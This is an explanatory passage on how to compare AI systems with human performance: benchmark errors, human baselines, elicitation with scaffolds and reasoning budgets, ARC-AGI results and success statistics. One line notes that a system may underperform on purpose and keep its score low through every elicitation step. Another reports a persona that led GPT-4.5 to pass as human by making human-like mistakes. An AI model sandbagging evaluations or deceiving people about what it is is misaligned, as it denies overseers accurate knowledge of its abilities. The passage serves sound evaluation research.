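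The table shows how the revisions changed the scores of four models on the questions without images.

| Model | All questions, before and after | Questions with a revised question or answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

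GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the revised questions. If its score on the other questions didn't change, the auditors must have revised the question or the answer in about a quarter of the items (9.95/38.04 ≈ 0.26).

The audit may exaggerate the gains somewhat. Because models were used in the checking, the auditors were more likely to notice a wrong answer if it differed from the models' answers than if it matched them. The auditors also worked for Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested, but its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors.

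Scores on the original test have risen substantially since its launch. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. An older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The *Humanity's Last Exam* section of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search and code. For the second figure, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked as wrong any answer that Mythos Preview had found on such a site.

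These scores probably understate what the models can do. If the 15.4% of answers that experts dispute are all wrong, and Fable 5 never matches one, its score of 55.5% means it answered about 66% of the sound questions correctly (55.5/0.846). A perfect system would score about 85% on the full test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by October 2026 the company had replaced the original test in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

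### Secret items and outside checks

FutureHouse and Alibaba could find these errors because HLE's organisers had published the questions and answers. Publishing them also let developers train models on them, deliberately or not, so the organisers keep another set of questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the public ones.

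Many testers now keep more of their tests private. Private tests make up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' main index. Keeping tests private limits contamination, but outsiders can't check whether the answer keys contain as many errors as HLE's did, so both sides of a dispute over a score have to take the key on trust.

It is also hard to keep questions secret when testing commercial models, because the questions have to pass through the developer's computers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain the data, which would have included the foundation's private puzzles. This decision protected the test but left the public without an independent result for a leading model.

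As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues published about 20% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam (about 109 of 544), selected to represent the whole. If outsiders found 11 wrong answers among them, they could expect about 44 more in the other 435, but they could not identify or correct them. To have those errors found and corrected, the designer could give the full test to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set of questions once a new set has replaced it. The designer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key and the pass mark before the first run. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the answers, but once the key is public, anyone can use it to check that nobody changed the key after seeing the results.

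## Measuring human performance

Once the tasks and answer key are ready, the designer needs a human score to compare with the system's. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks, under stated conditions. Developers often don't describe the group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities, cites a paper by Kevin Wei and others on this problem. Companies may claim that a model scores "above human average" without saying how expert those humans are.

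### Five human scores on one test

Suppose 20 mushroom experts look at 100 photographs and say whether each mushroom is poisonous. On each of 80 photographs, every expert has a 90% chance of being right. On each of the other 20, which show species that are easy to mistake for others, the chance is 40%. An AI system gets 84 right. The human scores in the table are invented.

| Human comparison | Correct | Did the system (84) do as well? |
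|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 60 | Yes |
| Average expert | 80 | Yes |
| Majority vote of five experts | 86 | No |
| Three experts who discuss each photograph | 88 | No |
| Best of the 20 experts | 91 | No |

Given the experts' individual chances of being right, a majority vote of five who answer independently is right about 99% of the ordinary photographs but only 32% of the lookalikes, because most of the voters usually make the same mistake. With 80 ordinary photographs and 20 lookalikes, the vote's expected score is 80 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.32 ≈ 86. A discussion can do better than a vote if the one person who knows the lookalike persuades the others, or worse if the most confident person is wrong.

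The best individual's score is partly due to luck. Even if all 20 experts were equally skilled, the highest score would probably be about 86 or 87. A fair comparison with the best expert would therefore require retesting that person on new photographs.

"Human level" could mean any of these five numbers, so anyone making the claim has to specify which one. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, beat generalist physicians working alone, but nobody compared it with a hospital team.

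### Whom to recruit

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a standard human baseline for all tests of general intelligence. The baseline is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school diploma in the United States. These people would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

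This proposal specifies a population, so another laboratory can repeat the measurement. It can also be stricter than it sounds, because most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The scores are surely related, so the actual proportion would be higher.

The proposal works less well for professional skills. If one adult in 300 is a doctor, a representative sample of 1,000 adults will include about three doctors, and its top 1% will be ten people. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile at diagnosis and still be worse than all three doctors. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, and they want further scrutiny of any system that scores this high.

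A representative sample suits claims about what people in general can do, such as recognising objects or following a conversation. A claim about accountants or translators needs qualified members of that profession. Giving an accountancy test to some ordinary adults is also useful, because if they do as well as the accountants, the test is probably not measuring accountancy.

### How many people, and how hard they try

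Some well-known claims that AI has beaten humans rest on data from very few people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a claim that a program had surpassed humans at classifying images, which was based on a single human annotator. They also examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, the language benchmark on which DeBERTa beat people, and found that for some tasks the published papers did not report how many people took part, how researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied.

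The number of people to test depends on the comparison. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average score of 25 people has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and the average of 100 people has a margin of about 2. Estimating the 99th percentile takes many more people, because in a sample of 100 the estimate depends on only one or two of them.

Participants also need a reason to try. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, pays per task, which rewards speed. Cowley and colleagues timed a few people before running their experiment there and set a rate that came to roughly $15 an hour. About 10% of their trials were easy questions or checks that participants were paying attention. A designer should use such checks to decide whose answers to discard, because discarding people for low scores on the test itself would raise the human average.

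*The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a comparison with people who had little reason to do their best. Researchers gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT wrote better forum replies than doctors did, but weak evidence about the advice those doctors give patients in their practices.

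### Time, tools, instructions and practice

Unlike programs, people get tired. Short sessions help, and giving each person the tasks in a different order keeps tiredness from always affecting the same ones. The designer should also record how long people take. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring a system's speed as well as its accuracy, because a correct answer that arrives too late may be useless.

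Giving people and models equal access to tools can favour the model. A model tested without the internet still has much of what it learned from the internet during training, while a doctor without reference books has to rely on memory. If the claim is about professional work, professionals should have the tools they normally use. Many now use AI, so the designer has to decide whether to allow it and then enforce the decision, since online participants can easily paste questions into a chatbot.

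People and AI systems should get the same instructions, and a small pilot study can check that these are clear to both. They should also get comparable practice, which they didn't when people first beat language models on the deeply nested sentences.

The experiment by Cowley and colleagues shows how much the amount of practice can matter. The researchers tested how well people and a simple image-recognition program learn a new kind of object from one example. Since people have already seen most real objects, the experiment used meaningless computer-generated shapes. Participants studied five kinds of shape, with five examples of each, and then one example of a sixth kind. They could look at blurred reminders while they sorted new shapes, so that a poor memory would not lower their scores. In the harder trials, the program got 79.6% right for the kinds seen five times, and people got 71.9%.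 For the kind seen only once, people got 70.4% right and the program got 36.7%.

### Reporting the result

Under the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should describe the people they tested and how they recruited them, give performance statistics, explain how they got participants to perform well, and list any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, which also covers the AI's side of the test. Each report included some of the recommended details, but coverage was inconsistent and a few details were missing from all three.

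Statistics on human performance should include the uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the choice of people. In the mushroom test, the system led the average expert by 4 points. To see whether this could be luck, take each photograph and subtract the share of experts who got it right from the system's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average of the 100 differences is the 4-point lead, and its 95% margin is about

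1.96 × SD/√100

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. If the system got 74 of the ordinary photographs and 10 of the lookalikes right, SD is about 0.33 and the margin is about 6 points. A different group of experts would add a little more uncertainty. The "yes" beside the average expert should therefore be "undecided".

A result can look too precise if its margin of error ignores variation between people. Cowley and colleagues give a 95% interval of 71.4–72.4% for people's accuracy on the harder shapes they had seen five times. The interval is so narrow that the researchers seem to have treated some 20,000 answers as independent, although only 134 people gave them. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, variation between people alone would give a margin of 1.7 points either way.

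### Failures that have nothing to do with the skill

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers put on puppet shows for babies, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care when testing machines, and describes three ways to do so.

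One way to compare humans and machines more fairly is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that people can't see can make an image-recognition program label a cat as a dog. This may not reflect a deep difference between human and machine vision, because the program receives every pixel exactly, while the human eye blurs fine detail. Researchers put a model of the retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that would still make them mislabel pictures. The altered cats now looked somewhat like dogs to people too, and people who saw them briefly often called them dogs.

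Another way to measure human performance is to give people the same limitation as the machine. One program labelled a pattern of meaningless stripes a "crossword puzzle". Nobody would normally call it that, but the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes, though, Firestone considers equal conditions "impossible or undesirable", because the same task can suit one side better. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising objects from small patches of a photograph dropped suddenly when the patches shrank below a critical size. Computer programs' accuracy declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that human vision works in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches using experiments on people. When another group used patches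 chosen for the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

Giving people and AI the same input format can be just as unfair to people. OpenAI's o3 did best on the coloured-grid puzzles when it received them as numbers, but giving people the numbers would mostly measure their patience rather than their ability to find the rule. If the claim is about finding the rule and not about seeing the picture, it would be fairer to let each use the format that suits it.

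The test designer should remove obstacles that lie outside the claimed skill and keep those that are part of it. For example, the test should avoid tiring participants if the claim is about recognising poisonous mushrooms, but not if it is about inspecting mushrooms on a conveyor belt for eight hours, because coping with fatigue is part of that skill.

A difference between people and machines can remain after obstacles are removed. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and neither blurred vision nor a restricted list of answers could explain the networks' failure. The failure was therefore much better evidence of a real limit in those networks, though not in later ones.

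Evaluators can easily excuse people's mistakes as lapses while treating a machine's as proof of inability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing people on the same tasks is the obvious remedy.

### Being as good as people and passing for one

A system can match human accuracy without behaving like a human. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a system that matches human accuracy "human-level" and one that behaves like a human "human-like". A human-like system would make similar mistakes to people, be unsure about similar things and vary in its answers as people do. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that the best image-recognition models beat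 people on most of the distorted or unusual image sets tested, but made different errors from people.

When a question has no correct answer, a high score may mean only that a system agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as humour, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. People rated the remarks on a sliding scale instead of choosing an option, which may have lowered agreement somewhat. Still, a model that learned to predict the official answers could score 90% and seem superhuman while disagreeing with most humans.

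*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, is the largest recent study of whether machines can pass for people. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests. In most of them, a judge saw one answer or conversation and had to say whether it came from a human or a machine. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for human judges.

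| Task | Human answers identified | AI answers identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Predicting where people look | 63% | 50% | 57% |

These figures are close to chance, but they depend heavily on the judges. In the eye-movement task, judges did no better than chance even at spotting recordings that the researchers had placed over the wrong picture, so a machine that fools them may not have learned how people look at things.

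Simple classification programs trained on examples did much better than the human judges on some tasks. In captioning, one program identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the AI answers. But the human judges had received no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave people and programs the same small number of examples, people did better on captions and colours, the programs did better on word associations, objects and eye movements, and they were roughly tied on conversation.

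Judges who could ask their own questions also did better. When they questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model by then, they identified the machine every time, sometimes because it refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI. Judges made mistakes with a Llama 3 model that lacked such safeguards, but fewer as the conversation went on. A claim that people cannot tell an AI from a human therefore has to specify the judges, their training and whether they may ask questions.

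Imitation was also a poor guide to ability. In conversations between two machines, judges took BlenderBot, a much weaker chatbot than today's models, for a human 67% of the time. They recognised conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time. A capable system may even have to hide its ability in order to pass as human. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that judges in another study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36% of the time without one. The persona worked partly by leading the model to make human-like mistakes. Someone who wants to know whether AI can match an accountant should therefore count the tax bills it calculates correctly and ignore whether its work looks like an accountant's.

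### The objection that people and AI work together

Some researchers think contests between people and AI measure the wrong thing. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises a *Science* article that objects to asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that such contests encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and that evaluators should instead measure how well people and AI perform together.

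In one study, making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. A hospital choosing an AI assistant for its doctors should therefore test the doctors with the assistant.

A claim that AI cannot match humans at a skill compares AI with people, so the score of a human-AI team cannot settle it. If a doctor with an AI gets 90% of diagnoses right, the AI alone might get 60% or 95%. Kulveit and colleagues accept that testing AI alone answers a different question, and they do not want to abandon such tests, but they object that researchers often treat that question as the only one. Their objection is a good reason to run more team tests, but it does not make the result of a contest between AI and humans any less true.

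Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving real software problems to people alone, to AI alone, and to teams of people and AI working either at the same time or in turns. Comparing the first two groups tests the ceiling claim. Comparing the teams with AI alone shows whether the people still add anything, which they may do even after AI has overtaken them. In the self-injury trial, the therapists apparently added nothing to the statistical model.

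## Getting the system's best performance

Like people, AI systems do better on a test when they understand the instructions and have enough time. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar computer games with two different scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The main difference was that the first scaffold let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the second also kept its earlier reasoning.

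An evaluator who tried only the first scaffold might have reported that AI was still well below people at learning new games. A run with one plain prompt, one attempt and the software's default limits carries the same risk, because the result depends on the setup as much as on the system.

Elicitation means getting a system to perform at its best. The table lists seven steps in rough order of cost, each added to the ones above it.

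| Step | Claim that survives if the system still fails |
|---|---|
| Clear instructions and answer format | It can't do the task when someone simply asks |
| Worked examples | It can't pick up the task from these examples |
| Longer reasoning | It can't work out the answer within this limit on length |
| Tools | It can't do the task in one attempt with these tools |
| Repeated attempts with selection | It can't produce a right answer that this method would select from this many attempts |
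| A purpose-built scaffold | The evaluators could not make it succeed with the time and money they had |
| Further training on the task | It can't learn the task from this amount of training |

Even the last claim concerns a single model.

### What each step adds

Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, but elaborate ones can make a system perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts on school mathematics problems. In a sample of 100 problems, asking for step-by-step working added 5 points for each of two older models and 2 points for GPT-5, which scored 97% without it. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower with a more elaborate prompt than with the simple one.

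A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), one prompt raised GPT-4o's factual accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.3. Each model answered only 100 questions, so small differences could be luck. An evaluator should try several prompts, including a short one, on practice items and use the best for the real test. The 2023 estimates of the gains from prompting are mostly out of date, because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into the models.

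Worked examples help only if their answers are right. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave human annotators and a language model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators got 60% of the test pairs right. The model got 80% when it learned from correctly labelled examples. It did worse when it learned from the annotators' labels, because only 53.8% of them were correct. Someone who tested the model only with the annotators' examples would have underestimated it.

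Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can add much more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than usual and up to 999 submissions per run. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

| Test | Larger token limit than usual | Best submission instead of first |
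|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two columns overlap, so they should not be added together, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The gain from more tokens on SWE-Bench Pro is small partly because its usual limit is already up to 16 million tokens, compared with 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large limits, where they solve harder tasks. A test with a small fixed limit can therefore miss some of the progress between generations.

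The right-hand column overstates what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model did not know which one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback. On a multiple-choice question with four options, feedback would guarantee success by the fourth guess, so the researchers were right to leave such questions out.

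Scores fell on most of the tests when only the first or last submission counted. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A fair test that allows repeated attempts needs a way to choose an answer without the answer key, such as taking the most common answer or running a program's own tests.

Tools help more in some cases than in others. Python helped o3 much more on the coloured-grid images than web search and code helped Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment that added parts of a scaffold separately. Adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and adding tools raised it by 3.3, but adding a new set of standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. A bigger scaffold is not always better, since a deliberately minimal one solved about 74% of the tasks in a well-known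 test of software repair.

A purpose-built scaffold can make a small model outperform a large one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four tests without one. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four.

Further training can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 models that had not yet had any training as assistants. Even with highly optimised instructions, these were often no better than chance at tasks such as judging whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers then had a model label the solutions itself. Starting from eight random labels, a search program added and revised labels to make this score as high as possible:

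U = α × P − I

P is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "correct", and α sets the balance between P and I. Training the model on the resulting labels worked as well as training it on the true ones. Nobody had supplied the answers, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

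A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case its score can stay low through all seven steps.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests show how much these steps can change a verdict. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first of them in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many it already has. Its puzzles use the same coloured-grid format as ConceptARC. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, usually with two to six examples of a hidden rule. The rule might be to move objects as if they were falling, or to remove everything except the largest shape. It changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers should not help much.

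Chollet thought that language models stored many small procedures and could retrieve and apply them, but could not combine them into a new procedure for an unfamiliar task. He also thought that making the models bigger would not change this. For years the scores supported him. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Simple programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, so the apparent limit applied to language models, not to computers in general.

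In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored far higher. When ARC Prize gave it 6 attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7% and used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $4,560. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each. Using about 172 times as much computing roughly halved o3's errors.

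The result refuted the claim that language models could not do well on these puzzles, but its cause is harder to identify because the length of reasoning, the number of attempts and the training on the task had all changed at once. Chollet wrote that no amount of extra computing would have produced such scores from GPT-4, so o3's training mattered as well as the amount of computing. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

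### Scores and costs on the later versions

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format and made the puzzles harder. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. A scaffold from the company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle. Scaffolds of this kind have the model propose solutions, check them against the examples and revise them. But GPT-5.2, a new model released in December 2025, nearly matched the scaffold's score for about a sixteenth of the cost. It scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

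By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Cheaper systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that have no instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

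(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

so an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores only 1%. At launch, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 later managed 0.43%, at a cost of about $10,000 for the whole test.

Failures that look like poor reasoning can come from the test setup. In one game, the player copies a picture by turning and dipping a bucket of paint. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action turned the bucket and another poured the paint, but never combined the two. GPT-5.6 Sol later got no further than the first level of the same game on the official leaderboard, but it finished all six levels when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off.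 These changes tripled the model's overall score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of scaffold. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at four of its six reasoning settings, with the cost of the whole test.

| Reasoning setting | Only the model's notes carry over | Earlier reasoning also carries over |
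|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

An evaluator who only raised the reasoning setting would have reached 62.7% and missed the larger gain from memory. The better scaffold also cost less at every setting, so a higher score does not always require more spending.

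The gap remains in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with one that keeps its reasoning between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard scaffold, 81.2%. The standard scaffold makes it easier to compare different companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the scaffold that keeps reasoning is fairer for testing whether AI can learn new games as well as people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. With that scaffold, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

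Comparing a system's cost with a person's requires deciding what to count. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimated that the energy their brains used was worth less than a tenth of a cent. The payment is the relevant figure when choosing between hiring a person and running a model, while the energy cost is relevant to studying how efficiently brains and computers learn.

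### When elicitation goes too far

Some kinds of help supply the skill the test is meant to measure. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip, but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require a general ability to learn new skills.

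Large models may also have learned the format. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The foundation believes that this familiarity raises scores on the first two versions, but does not know by how much.

Testing the same skill in a different format can help detect whether a high score comes from training on similar tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it improved much less over its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The Witness results fit training on similar games, but they come from one small private test and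 can't show what data Anthropic used.

A hand-built scaffold can contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University worked with ARC Prize on a scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game they knew but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill at the first game evidently came from the people who built the scaffold. Similarly, the scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* may contain reasoning by the stronger models that wrote them. The evaluator can check for this by freezing the scaffold before anyone sees the test items, then trying it with a much weaker model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, most of the skill probably comes from the scaffold.

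The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reasonable rule that Chollet proposed. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the developer did not create them for the test, and rejects scaffolds that contain knowledge of the test's format. This rule suits a claim about what a model can do. If the claim covers any system that people can build, a specialised scaffold is also legitimate, provided it works on new items and the evaluator reports the human labour that went into it.

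Training is harder to judge, because it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. To check for this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which a model could not have known about. Their method did no better than chance at predicting it. Training on correct labels could probably have taught the model that preference, so success after such training is good evidence that the model can learn the task, but weaker evidence that it could already do it.

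### What to report

An evaluator should report at least the following about the effort to get a system's best performance:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting;
- the prompts and worked examples, and how many others the evaluator tried;
- the tools and scaffold, how long people spent building them, and whether those people had seen the test items;
- any known training on the test's format;
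- the limits on tokens and time, and how often the system reached them;
- the number of attempts, how the evaluator chose among them, and whether the system found out which were right;
- the score and the cost per task, at two or more levels of spending.

McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of computing budgets. For the inheritance-tax test, an evaluator might report that a model solved 71% of the cases in one attempt, at $0.40 per case. Given a spreadsheet and scored on its most common answer from ten attempts, it solved 79%, at $6 per case. The evaluator would also note that two engineers spent a week on the scaffold and saw only practice cases. Since the extra spending added 8 percentage points, the evaluator should try a larger budget before describing 79% as the model's best.

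## What a failure or a plateau allows one to conclude

If a system fails every time, even after an evaluator has spent the whole budget trying to make it succeed, the conclusion one can draw depends partly on the number of tries. Suppose a system gets none of 100 randomly drawn inheritance-tax cases right. If the tries are independent and its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. For large n, the upper bound after n failures in n tries is roughly 3/n. With only 20 tries, it is about 14%.

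The attempts have to be independent. A system that fails a case once will often fail it again, so in the worst case, ten attempts at each of ten cases count as only ten independent attempts. The system could then fail all 100 and still might be able to solve up to 26% of such cases.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still matter when a task allows repeated attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That is enough for a burglar who can keep trying to open a safe, but it doesn't help an accountant who can file only one tax return.

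The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually run a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. It is tempting to take the 20% success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% instead, but that method gives too low a figure on average. The formula with C has no such bias.

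Pass@k is a fair measure only if the user can recognise a correct answer, as a mathematician with a proof checker can. A patient given 100 different diagnoses is not much better off than a patient with none if they can't tell which one is correct. High values of k also matter in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

Without a way to check answers, one can let the attempts vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer is m votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

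pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

Voting removes occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more frequent. When an answer must lead by three votes to win (m = 3), voting raises a success rate of 90% to 99.9% but lowers one of 40% to 23%.

### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. If the steps succeed independently, a ten-step task with a 90% success rate per step succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 99% success rate per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

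| Success rate per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

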